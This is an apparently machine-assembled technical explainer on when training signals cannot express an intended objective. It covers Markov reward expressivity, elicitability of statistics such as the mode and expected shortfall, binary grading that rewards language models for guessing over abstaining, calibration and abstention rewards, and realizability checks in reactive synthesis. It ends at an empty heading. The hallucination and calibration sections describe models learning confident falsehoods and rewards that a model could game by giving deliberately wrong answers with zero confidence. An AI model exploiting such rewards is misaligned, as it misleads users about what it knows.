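# Detecting that an intended objective cannot be represented by the training signal

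## What it means for a training signal to be unable to represent a goal

Machine learning replaces explicit instructions with a training signal, a measure of how well a system is doing that an optimisation procedure pushes up or down. The signal may be a numerical reward, a count of errors, human judgements of which response is better, or a suite of tests that a program has to pass. The intended objective is the behaviour or outcome the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The designer chooses a signal from a signal class, such as all reward functions of a certain form, and may choose badly. A less familiar problem is that the class may contain no signal that ranks behaviour as the intended objective requires. In that case, neither choosing more carefully nor training more will help. For some signal classes, the designer can find out mathematically, before training,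 whether a suitable signal exists.

### Losses, rewards and policies

A loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. For a system that sorts inputs into two categories, the simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) defines the system's risk as its expected loss on the inputs it will receive, and its empirical risk as its average loss on the available examples. Training usually means searching for a system with low empirical risk, in the hope that its risk will be low too.

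In reinforcement learning, a system acts over time, and training tries to increase a reward, which is the training signal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot has two states, high battery and low battery. Its possible actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go home to recharge. Searching on a low battery has a fixed probability of draining it. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 each time the robot is stranded and has to be rescued. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement that the description of the state include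 everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) distinguishes Markov policies, which depend only on the current state, from general policies, which may depend on the whole history. Rewards can be divided in the same way, and a Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

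The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number below 1. At γ = 0.9, a can that the robot collects ten steps later than another adds about 0.35 times as much to the return. A policy's score is its expected return from the starting state, and training searches for the policy with the highest score. The designer therefore specifies what to achieve, and the optimisation finds how to achieve it. This means the reward must express the whole objective, which is a safe thing to rely on if the reward hypothesis is true. The reward hypothesis is that maximising expected cumulative reward can capture every goal.

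### Four different failures

Sometimes no system can do what the designer demands, regardless of the training signal. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, a 2019 work on programs that respond continually to their surroundings, describes an arbiter that controls two processes' access to a shared resource. One requirement is that requests lead to grants. Another forbids any grant while a certain input, controlled by the environment, is false. If the environment keeps that input false, no program can grant a request without breaking the second requirement.

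In other cases a system could behave as the designer wants, but no member of the signal class expresses the objective. Write Π_G for the acceptable policies, Π_B for the unacceptable ones, 𝓡 for the signal class and J_R(π) for the score of policy π under reward R. The objective is inexpressible when

$$\neg\,\exists R \in \mathcal{R} \ \text{ such that } \ J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi') \ \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi_G,\ \pi' \in \Pi_B.$$

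A training signal cannot represent a goal when no reward function R in the class scores every acceptable policy strictly above every unacceptable one. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) introduced sets of acceptable policies as one way to state a task, and *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) uses the same strict inequality to test whether a reward expresses such a set. On Abel and Ho's account, a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences over policies that it induces, so those preferences are what need to be checked.

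The data may also fail to single out a suitable member even when one exists. Designers of language models often fit a reward model, a learned function that scores responses, to human comparisons between responses to the same prompt. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) points out that adding an amount to every score that depends only on the prompt leaves all these comparisons unchanged. This offset doesn't affect which response to a given prompt scores best. But if the designer also requires the average score to stay above a fixed welfare threshold, the offset can change which policies pass, and no number of comparisons will reveal it. The offset cancels if the designer instead requires an improvement over some baseline policy, but that is a different constraint. Whether an objective is identifiable can therefore depend on how the reward model is used. Similar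 results exist for rewards inferred from observed behaviour.

Finally, the designer may choose an unsuitable signal even though a suitable one is available. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. The designer could instead give a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The number of captured pieces is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the designer optimises in place of the intended objective.

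The last three can look much the same from outside, because in each the score is high and the behaviour is wrong. They need different remedies, though, and the mistake most likely to waste a lot of effort is treating an inexpressible objective as a shortage of data. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* notes that if the true reward lies outside the family of functions the designer is fitting, the resulting error may not vanish with more comparisons.

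### Two answers that should differ

The smallest example of an inexpressible objective has two steps. An assistant answers twice, and each answer is A or B. The designer wants one A and one B, in either order. We assume that the reward depends only on the answer given, so it consists of two numbers, r(A) and r(B), and we ignore discounting for now.

| Answers | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
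| A, then B | yes | r(A) + r(B) |
| B, then A | yes | r(A) + r(B) |
| A, then A | no | 2r(A) |
| B, then B | no | 2r(B) |

The objective requires both of these:

$$r(A) + r(B) > 2r(A)$$
$$r(A) + r(B) > 2r(B)$$

Adding the inequalities gives 2r(A) + 2r(B) > 2r(A) + 2r(B), which is impossible, so no reward of this kind works. Training favours choosing whichever of A or B has the larger reward twice. If the rewards are equal, all four sequences tie, which is the best result this class of signal can achieve.

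Discounting does not make the goal representable. With a discount factor γ above 0, "A, then B" beats "A, then A" only if r(B) > r(A), and it beats "B, then B" only if r(A) > r(B), so it cannot beat both. Giving different rewards on the first and second turns does not help either. The returns of the two acceptable sequences still add up to the same total as the returns of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable sequences cannot both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues use essentially this case, with two states and two actions, to prove that some tasks have no Markov reward.

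Rewards that vary by turn can achieve something weaker, which is to make one acceptable sequence score highest. If the reward is 1 for A on the first turn and 1 for B on the second, "A, then B" scores highest, with 2, and training on this signal would produce answers that differ. But "B, then A", which the designer also finds acceptable, scores 0, below both of the sequences the designer wanted to rule out. If "A, then B" were ever unavailable, the signal would favor repeating an answer over giving two different ones.

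Letting the reward depend on the previous answer fixes this. The reward is 1 when the second answer differs from the first, and 0 otherwise, so both acceptable sequences get 1 and both unacceptable ones get 0. Storing the first answer in the state has the same effect and makes the reward Markov again.

With only two answers, the example does seem to show just a badly described state, since Sutton and Barto expect the state to carry whatever matters from the past. Whether a goal is "inexpressible" always depends on the signal class and the description of the state, and Abel and colleagues deliberately hold the description fixed. They don't simply allow every history-dependent reward because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length (twenty answers of A or B already make about a million), and a reward over all of them is a poor target for learning, so a designer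 has to know which part of the past to keep.

Larger tasks have the same structure. Abel and colleagues observe that in a grid world where the state is the agent's position, no Markov reward captures "always move in the same direction" if any direction is allowed. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses a task in which an agent must visit a coffee machine and then an office. Arriving at the office should earn 1 if the agent has already visited the coffee machine and 0 if it hasn't, but its position alone doesn't show whether it has. A reward computed from camera images can also give two scenes the same score when they produce identical images but differ in a relevant way that the cameras miss, a limitation *Rewarding DINO* (2026) acknowledges in its own model.

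Two details of the definition affect how worrying a negative answer is. First, the definition can treat policies as different even when they differ only in a state the agent never reaches. One of the inexpressible tasks of Abel and colleagues accepts one such policy and rejects the other. No reward can separate the two, but nobody watching the agent could either, so nothing of practical value is lost. Second, the definition may or may not require all acceptable policies to score equally. Suppose the designer wants at least one A. Setting r(A) = 1 and r(B) = 0 puts all three acceptable sequences above "B, then B", which satisfies the formula. If the designer also requires the three to tie for the best score, then r(A) must equal r(B), and "B, then B" ties with them. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks can be expressed under the looser criterion but not the stricter one. The looser criterion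 is enough for a designer who only wants the optimum to be acceptable.

### What "realizable" means in different fields

The literature on these questions uses the word "realizable" in several senses, and they do not track the same failure.

In learning theory, Diochnos calls learning realizable when the hypothesis class, the set of functions the learner can choose from, contains every function that might be the true one. A weaker version requires only a hypothesis with zero risk, which may disagree with the truth on inputs that never occur. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) applies this idea to rewards learned from human feedback. It assumes that the true reward is linear, with an unknown parameter for the learner to find, but fitting a linear model does not guarantee this.

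Learning theory also has a fallback, called agnostic learning, in which the learner drops the assumption that its class contains the target function and aims for the best function in the class. Training on an inexpressible objective can fail more badly. The agnostic learner lacks a perfect hypothesis but still has the right loss, whereas here the loss itself is wrong, so the best-scoring policy may be far from acceptable. For example, "A, then A" scores best whenever r(A) is the larger reward.

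Reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers from logical specifications, defines realizability in terms of a game. As *SemML 2.0* (2026) describes it, the environment and the system take turns setting their own signals forever, and the specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that always wins. The arbiter has no such strategy. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a winning strategy can be unsatisfactory for robot supervisors. The paper's specifications require good behaviour only if the environment meets certain assumptions, so a controller can sometimes win by making those assumptions fail. Some of the synthesised controllers entered cycles from which the robot could never reach its goal.

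A related branch of program synthesis restricts the search instead. *Unrealizability Logic* (2022) calls a problem unrealizable when no program within a given search space meets the specification. *Automating Unrealizability Logic* (2024) gives the example of making two variables, x and y, equal. Copying y into x would do this, but each program in the grammar under study can produce only a bounded range of values for x, while y can be anything. This resembles an inexpressible objective because the task is easy but the permitted language is too small. Abel and colleagues say that a reward "realizes" a task when the scores it induces satisfy the task's constraints.

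These ideas are clearer if each has its own term. A specification is *realizable* when some system can satisfy it whatever inputs the environment sends. An objective is *expressible* when some member of the signal class ranks behaviour as the objective requires, and *identifiable* when the available data rule out every rival objective that would lead to different behaviour. The learning-theory sense of "realizable" can be replaced with the plain statement that the class contains the true function.

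### What a check before training may assume

The most demanding checks need both a formal statement of the goal and a model of the environment. Abel and colleagues assume that the designer knows every state, action and transition probability, which lets them decide whether any Markov reward expresses the task. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. A designer who is unsure which environment the system will inhabit may therefore wrongly conclude that a suitable reward exists.

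If a designer has a formal goal but no detailed model of the environment, a check has to hold for every environment the designer is willing to allow. Reactive synthesis works this way, with explicit assumptions about what the environment may do. The two-answer proof needed no transition probabilities because the answers were the whole history.

Often the designer has neither a known true reward nor real trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, start from a task description in ordinary language and a list of what the system can observe. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, turn these into a few measurable features, such as the share of a population in critical condition. Without running the environment, they then generate synthetic trajectories by drawing feature totals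 at random from plausible ranges, collect preferences between pairs of them, and fit a weight to each feature. On pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway driving, the resulting rewards agreed better with the true reward than rewards that a language model wrote directly. However, measuring that agreement required the true reward and 500 real trajectories, which such a designer would not have.

The method builds a reward and is not designed to test whether one exists, but one version of its fitting step could expose a contradiction. That step searches for weights that give the preferred trajectory in each pair the higher score. If the only features are the number of As and the number of Bs, and differing answers are preferred to both "A, then A" and "B, then B", no weights can satisfy both preferences. This is the same contradiction as before, found without a formal goal. Its meaning is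 less certain, because a missing feature or a careless judge can also produce it.

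## Which quantities a loss function can ask for, from 1985

Statisticians found the same kind of contradiction in forecasting long before anyone proved it for rewards. A forecaster reports a number r, the outcome is y, and a loss function L(r, y) sets the penalty. The designer wants r to be a particular statistic of the forecaster's beliefs about y, such as the mean. Statisticians call that statistic "elicitable", their word for expressible, if some loss has a lower expected value for the correct report than for any other. The signal class here is every loss that depends on one report and one outcome. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, traces the idea to Osband's 1985 work and the word to a 2008 paper by Lambert, Pennock and Shoham.

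Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties* that machine learning can estimate a statistic by minimising empirical risk exactly when the statistic is elicitable. Elicitability also matters for a system trained another way, if its designers use an average loss to tune or test it.

### Means and medians

Squared error, (r − y)², elicits the mean. Its expected value splits into two parts:

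$$E[(r-Y)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (r - E[Y])^2$$

The forecaster can't change the first part, and the second is smallest when r equals the mean. Absolute error, |r − y|, elicits the median. Moving r slightly to the right increases its distance from every outcome on the left and reduces its distance from every outcome on the right by the same amount, so the move lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies to the right. If the outcome is 0 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3, a report of 3 minimizes expected squared error and a report of 0 minimizes expected absolute error.

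Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price to show what happens when forecasts are scored without first naming the target statistic. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and always reported the true mean, while a "pessimist" always reported 0.05. The pessimist narrowly won under absolute error, with an average loss of 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. The statistician's only mistake was to report the mean when absolute error elicits the median, which in this simulation was 0.455 times the mean. A forecaster who reported the median had an average loss of 0.86. The signal was badly chosen from a class that contains a good one, and naming the target statistic first would have prevented this.

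### The level-set test

For other statistics there is no loss to choose, and Osband's test can often show this in a few lines. Suppose two distributions have the same value of the statistic. If the statistic is elicitable, every mixture of the two must have that value as well. This is because the expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected losses under its parts, so a report that is best for both parts is also best for the mixture. (A level set is the set of all distributions that share a value, and the test requires it to be convex.)

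Variance fails. An outcome that is certain to be 0 has variance 0, and so does an outcome that is certain to be 1. If some loss L elicited variance, a report of 0 would have to beat a report of 1/4 in both cases:

$$L(0,0) < L(\tfrac14,0), \qquad L(0,1) < L(\tfrac14,1)$$

Averaging the two inequalities shows that reporting 0 also gives a lower expected loss than reporting 1/4 when the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability. But the variance is then 1/4, so the expected loss would have to be lower for 1/4, and no loss function can meet both requirements. Adding inequalities that the objective requires also produced the contradiction in the two-answer example.

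The test needs only two distributions that the designer considers possible, with no data or training run. Its result depends on which distributions the designer considers possible. For variance, *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) gives a proof that mixes two distributions with different means. If the designer knew that every possible distribution had the same mean m, the variance would be the expected value of (y − m)², and squared error could elicit it.

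Expected shortfall, a measure of financial risk, is the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst half. A guaranteed loss of 1 has an expected shortfall of 1. So does a gamble that loses 2 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise, because its worst half is an even split between 2 and 0. Tossing a coin to decide between the two gives a loss of 2 with probability 1/8, 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The worst half now averages 1.25 rather than 1, so expected shortfall fails too. Gneiting proved this in general, and suggested that it may partly explain why so little had been written about evaluating forecasts of expected shortfall. Risk-sensitive goals in reinforcement learning have a related problem, since a policy's score is also an expected value.

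### Statistics that pass and still fail

A statistic can pass the test and still have no suitable loss. Steinwart and colleagues prove that passing guarantees a suitable loss for a single-number statistic on bounded densities if the statistic varies continuously with the distribution and arbitrarily small changes to a distribution can push it up or down. They also show that, under these conditions, the designer can find a loss that keeps rising as the report moves further from the true value in either direction. This helps in practice because training rarely reaches the exact minimum.

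The mode, the point where a density is highest, violates the continuity condition. Gneiting left open whether it is elicitable, and Heinrich (2014), in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, proved that it is not, even though its level sets are convex. The proof used densities with a very tall, thin peak that holds almost none of the probability, so a sample of any size may contain no point near it. Such densities may not matter in applications, but Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved the same result for continuous densities with a single peak.

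The argument starts from the fact that a nearly flat density on an interval can have its peak anywhere. Two sequences of such densities, one peaking at x₁ and the other at x₂, can approach the same flat distribution. Reporting x₁ must have the lower expected loss along the first sequence, and reporting x₂ along the second, so the two reports must have equal expected losses under the flat distribution. Applying this to enough intervals shows that, for almost every outcome, the loss cannot depend on the report.

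Designers can still approximate the mode. Gneiting notes that a loss of 0 within a distance c of the outcome and 1 beyond it elicits the midpoint of the most probable interval of width 2c, which approaches the mode as c shrinks if the densities are continuous. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler point out that the plain 0–1 loss elicits the mode when outcomes are discrete, such as the options in a multiple-choice question.

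### Asking for more than one number

A designer who needs the variance of Y can have the forecaster report the mean of Y and the mean of Y². Squared error elicits both means, and the variance is the second minus the square of the first. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, therefore ask how many numbers the forecaster must report to determine a statistic, instead of whether the statistic is elicitable alone. The variance requires two, but they have to restrict which intermediate quantities count, because a single real number can encode a whole distribution and every statistic would otherwise require only one.

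They had conjectured that this kind of repair works only when the reported numbers can be converted into statistics that are each elicitable alone. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, refuted this by showing that expected shortfall becomes elicitable, under mild conditions, when the forecaster also reports the value at risk, the threshold where the bad tail begins. By contrast, Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, showed that the mode cannot be computed from a short list of elicitable quantities that meet a standard regularity condition.

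The other repair is to use a loss that depends on several independent outcomes, which *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) studies. Half the squared difference between two draws has an expected value equal to the variance, so squared error against that quantity elicits the variance with a single report. However, some events, such as tomorrow's weather, happen only once, and many training sets contain just one outcome for each situation.

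The most a loss function can elicit is the whole distribution, from which any statistic can be computed. A proper scoring rule is a loss that a forecaster minimises in expectation by reporting their true probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, the best-known example is the Brier score, (q − a)², where q is the stated probability and a is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is squared error again, which elicits the mean, and the mean of a is the probability of the event.

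### Guessing against "I don't know"

Tests of language models often give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This is the 0–1 loss with its sign reversed, so it elicits the most probable answer but not how probable that answer is. Suppose the designer wants the model to answer when it is confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above 0, and no grader of this form can express the designer's objective. A model that guesses at p = 0.01 makes 99 false statements on average for each point it earns, and it still outscores a model that abstains.

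Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state this as a formal result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It holds whatever the model believes about the right answer, and they argue that it explains why confident falsehoods survive later training. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a falsehood. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

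Kalai and colleagues blame grading for only some errors. The pretraining loss is a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic one, and tends to produce a calibrated model, whose answers at 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. A calibrated model still makes mistakes about arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

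The benchmark survey shows how developers measure models. Inferring models' behaviour from it assumes that developers optimise for those measurements. Kalai and colleagues also reproduce calibration charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The drop in calibration fits the argument but doesn't isolate the effect of grading.

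Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. Stating the threshold matters because a cautious model and a bold one would each be best under different hidden penalties. The scheme still treats a harmless slip and a dangerous one alike, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

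### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model report a confidence q along with its answer, and train it on

$$R = a - (q - a)^2,$$

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For any given answer, the best q is the true probability p that it is right. With that q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

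Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score can also favor deliberate errors, since a surely wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, while an answer with an even chance of being right scores about −0.19 on average. Giving correctness more weight reduces this problem but can't eliminate it, because the logarithmic penalty is so steep near zero that a deliberate error always scores better than an answer with a small enough chance of being right.

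Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that high confidence was often unwarranted. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last two columns average results over six datasets not used in training.

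| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In the second row, both calibration errors equal the model's error rate (0.37 is 1 − 0.63, and 0.46 is 1 − 0.54), which is what a model would get by claiming certainty every time. The theory predicts roughly this result, because the model's reward didn't depend on q. Asking the same model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence only lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term reached 0.09 without such reasoning, so most of the improvement seems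 to come from the reward.

The advantage over a separate classifier is much smaller, though the classifier requires training and running a second model. On mathematics problems, the Brier term cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy barely changed (72.7% against 72.9%). One of the classifiers matched that calibration error. On unfamiliar datasets, the error was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

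*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends this idea by applying calibration rewards to distributions over answers instead of single answers, and *RL-ARC* (2026) extends it by also using confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that when the correct labels are known, a designer can minimise the scoring rule directly and reach the same optimum without the noise of reinforcement learning.

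### Training a model to abstain

A designer can also keep "I don't know" as an answer and give it its own reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) credits Godin and colleagues with a 2019 three-valued reward for question answering. A common version gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.5.

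*TruthRL* (2025) compared this three-valued reward with a two-valued one under GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The two-valued reward gives an abstention and a false answer the same score, so training doesn't favor abstaining over answering falsely. The model quickly stopped abstaining almost entirely under that reward, but kept abstaining under the three-valued one.

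A reward with only two values can be enough to teach a model to abstain, if abstaining and answering wrongly get different scores. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a two-valued reward that does not penalise expressions of uncertainty. Qwen3-8B had rarely abstained before, but after training with this reward it abstained on 55.2% of questions in one benchmark and 27.5% in another, mostly where it would otherwise have been wrong. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

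But a reward that expresses the objective may still train a model badly. *KARL* (2026) found that a fixed 1, 0, −1 reward can make a model abstain too much early in training. Hard questions produce many groups of only wrong answers and abstentions, in which abstaining scores above average. Once every response in a group abstains, the rewards are equal and learning stops, even if the model could have learned some of the answers. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) analyses this collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the remedy of Kalai and colleagues. It favours combining a correctness reward with a scoring rule on stated confidence, as Damani and colleagues do, with more weight on correctness.

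*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) keeps abstention as an action for models that search for information, but adjusts the reward for abstaining to each question. That reward is 1 minus the model's estimated chance of success, so answering has the higher expected reward when that chance exceeds one half. The paper also adds a penalty that changes during training to discourage collapse.

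## Checking whether any program can meet a specification, from 1989

A model rewarded for abstaining can always write "I don't know", but no program could meet the specification for the arbiter, which controlled access to a shared resource. When a designer writes such requirements in logic, a computer can check whether any program can meet them before anyone builds or trains anything. *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* (Pnueli, 2006) traces the problem to 1965, when the logician Alonzo Church posed it for circuits. In 1989, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner published the version that current tools use.

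### Formulas about time

Most of these tools take requirements written in linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of time steps. Besides "and", "or" and "not", LTL has four main operators.

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G (always) | at this step and every later one | G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂): two processes never hold a resource at once |
| F (eventually) | at this step or some later one | F g₁: the first process gets the resource at some point |
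| X (next) | at the next step | X g₁: the first process gets the resource at the next step |
| U (until) | one condition holds until another does, and the other does come | locked U code: the door stays locked until someone enters the code |

Designers can nest the operators. G(r → F g) means every request eventually leads to a grant, and GF g means grants happen infinitely often.

Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, separate safety requirements, which rule out bad events, from liveness requirements, which call for good ones. A system that breaks "never both at once" does so at a definite step. No finite run can break "every request eventually leads to a grant", because the grant may still come. A test that stops after an hour therefore can't show whether the system meets that requirement.

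### A game against the environment

Around 1981, Pnueli recounts, Wolper and Emerson each concluded that a program exists for every satisfiable specification, meaning one that some sequence of inputs and outputs makes true. This is right only if the environment cooperates. Pnueli and Rosner treated the environment as an opponent in an endless game. In each round the environment picks the inputs E, and the system answers with outputs S, knowing only the inputs so far. A strategy is therefore a function s from the history of inputs to an output:

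$$S_t = s(E_0, E_1, \dots, E_t)$$

The system needs one strategy that makes the formula true for every infinite sequence of inputs.

Arteche and Hermo (2021), in *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments*, give a small example of a specification that is satisfiable but unrealizable. The input p and the output q are each 0 or 1, and the output now must equal the next input:

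$$\mathbf{G}\,(q \leftrightarrow \mathbf{X}\,p)$$

If p and q both stay at 1 forever, the formula is true, so it is satisfiable. But the system has to commit to q before it sees the next p, and the environment can then choose the opposite. (The reverse requirement, that the next output must equal the input now, is easy to meet by remembering one input.) For the first two steps, the difference comes down to the quantifiers:

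$$\text{satisfiable:}\quad \exists p_0\, \exists q_0\, \exists p_1\; (q_0 = p_1) \qquad \text{true}$$
$$\text{realizable:}\quad \forall p_0\, \exists q_0\, \forall p_1\; (q_0 = p_1) \qquad \text{false}$$

This objective is expressible, since a reward of 1 for every match ranks behaviour correctly. But if the inputs are fair coin tosses, every policy matches half of them on average, no matter how long it trains. Adding memory fixed the two-answer example, but it doesn't help here because the policy would need to know future inputs.

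Ordinary testing can fail to show that a specification is unrealizable. Suppose the output has to match the next input only once, at any time. This is still unrealizable, because the environment can always make the next input the opposite of the output. Yet for any finite list of fixed input sequences, some program passes them all. It waits until only one sequence on the list fits the inputs so far, then outputs that sequence's next entry. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* uses this argument to show that sometimes no finite set of input sequences can prove a specification unrealizable. The proof requires an environment that adapts its inputs to the system's outputs.

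### What the check costs

For a safety requirement, the check starts with every state that meets the requirement. It then deletes any state where some input from the environment would lead outside the remaining set however the system replies, and repeats this until there are no more states to delete. The specification is realizable if, for all possible first inputs, the system can start in one of the remaining states.

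The tool must first translate a general LTL formula into an automaton, a machine that reads sequences and accepts those for which the formula is true. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. It may also allow several moves at a step, and removing that ambiguity can increase its size exponentially again. No algorithm avoids this doubly exponential growth in the worst case. Pnueli says the result discouraged research on the subject for a long time.

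The usual way round it is to restrict the logic. In the fragment called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, the main condition has the form

$$(\mathbf{GF}\,a_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathbf{GF}\,a_m) \rightarrow (\mathbf{GF}\,g_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathbf{GF}\,g_n),$$

where the a's are assumptions about the environment and the g's are guarantees that the system must provide. The designer can add rules for the starting state and for single steps. Bloem and colleagues solve the game in a number of steps proportional to mnN², where N is the number of states and each step handles a whole set of states at once. N doubles with every yes-or-no variable, so twenty variables already give about a million states, but the cost is now singly exponential. Arteche and Hermo proved that checking the safety fragment of LTL is also complete for single exponential time, where other researchers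 had conjectured double.

Bloem and colleagues tried their method on an arbiter for a commercial chip bus, which decides which of several devices may use the bus. Producing a circuit took a few seconds for two devices, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. Deciding whether the specification was realizable took only a small fraction of that time, and a designer who needs only that answer can skip the rest. Designers who need the full logic can use Spot's *ltlsynt*, which accepts any LTL formula.

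### Finding the requirements at fault

A bare "unrealizable" gives an engineer little help in repairing a specification with dozens of requirements. A tool can also return a counterstrategy, which is a winning strategy for the environment. For the arbiter that must answer requests but may not grant any while an access signal is false, *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* gives a very short counterstrategy in which the environment sends a single request and then keeps every input false. Counterstrategies for larger specifications can be too big to read. In *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, Ehlers and Raman (2014) describe tools that let the engineer play the system's side against the counterstrategy, but they consider this hard work when there are many variables.

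A tool can also return an unrealizable core, a set of requirements that is unrealizable but becomes realizable if any one is removed. The arbiter has two cores, each consisting of the ban on grants and the promise to answer one of the two processes. Weakening one promise therefore leaves the other conflict in place. The designer can resolve both conflicts by assuming that the access signal is true infinitely often. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, identify missing assumptions like this as a common cause of unrealizability and give an algorithm that looks for one that restricts the environment as little as possible. The algorithm does not establish whether the real environment will satisfy the assumption.

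The simplest way to find a core is to delete requirements one at a time, repeating the realizability check after each deletion. If the remaining requirements are still unrealizable, the tool leaves the deleted one out, and otherwise restores it. One pass is enough, because removing requirements from a realizable specification never makes it unrealizable, so a requirement the tool restored will still be necessary after later deletions.

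Spectra, a specification language with a set of analysis tools, speeds this up by deleting requirements in blocks. It tests each half of the list alone, then tries removing smaller pieces. Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, added an algorithm called QuickCore that also chooses a good order. Their example is a lift serving three floors, with nine guarantees:

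- The lift starts on floor 1.
- It moves at most one floor at a time.
- It does not move up when there are no requests.
- It eventually answers requests from each floor (three guarantees).
- It visits each floor infinitely often (three guarantees).

QuickCore first removes the last six guarantees together. The remaining guarantees are realizable, so the core must include at least one of the six. Further deletions leave only one of them, "visit floor 2 infinitely often". The algorithm also keeps one of the two movement rules, the ban on moving up without requests. It keeps the starting floor too, since otherwise the lift could start on floor 2 and stay there. These three guarantees form a core, and the environment defeats them by never pressing a button.

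The lift has five other cores, and all six contain the ban on moving up without requests. An engineer who wants to repair the specification by weakening a single guarantee therefore has to weaken that one. Maoz and Shalom found more than one core in 28 of 40 unrealizable specifications that undergraduates had written for Lego robots. A typical core contained about 5 of 25 guarantees, which leaves much less to read, but Maoz and Shalom did not test whether engineers find this helpful. Professionals may also make different mistakes from students.

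### Two autopilot rules that clash

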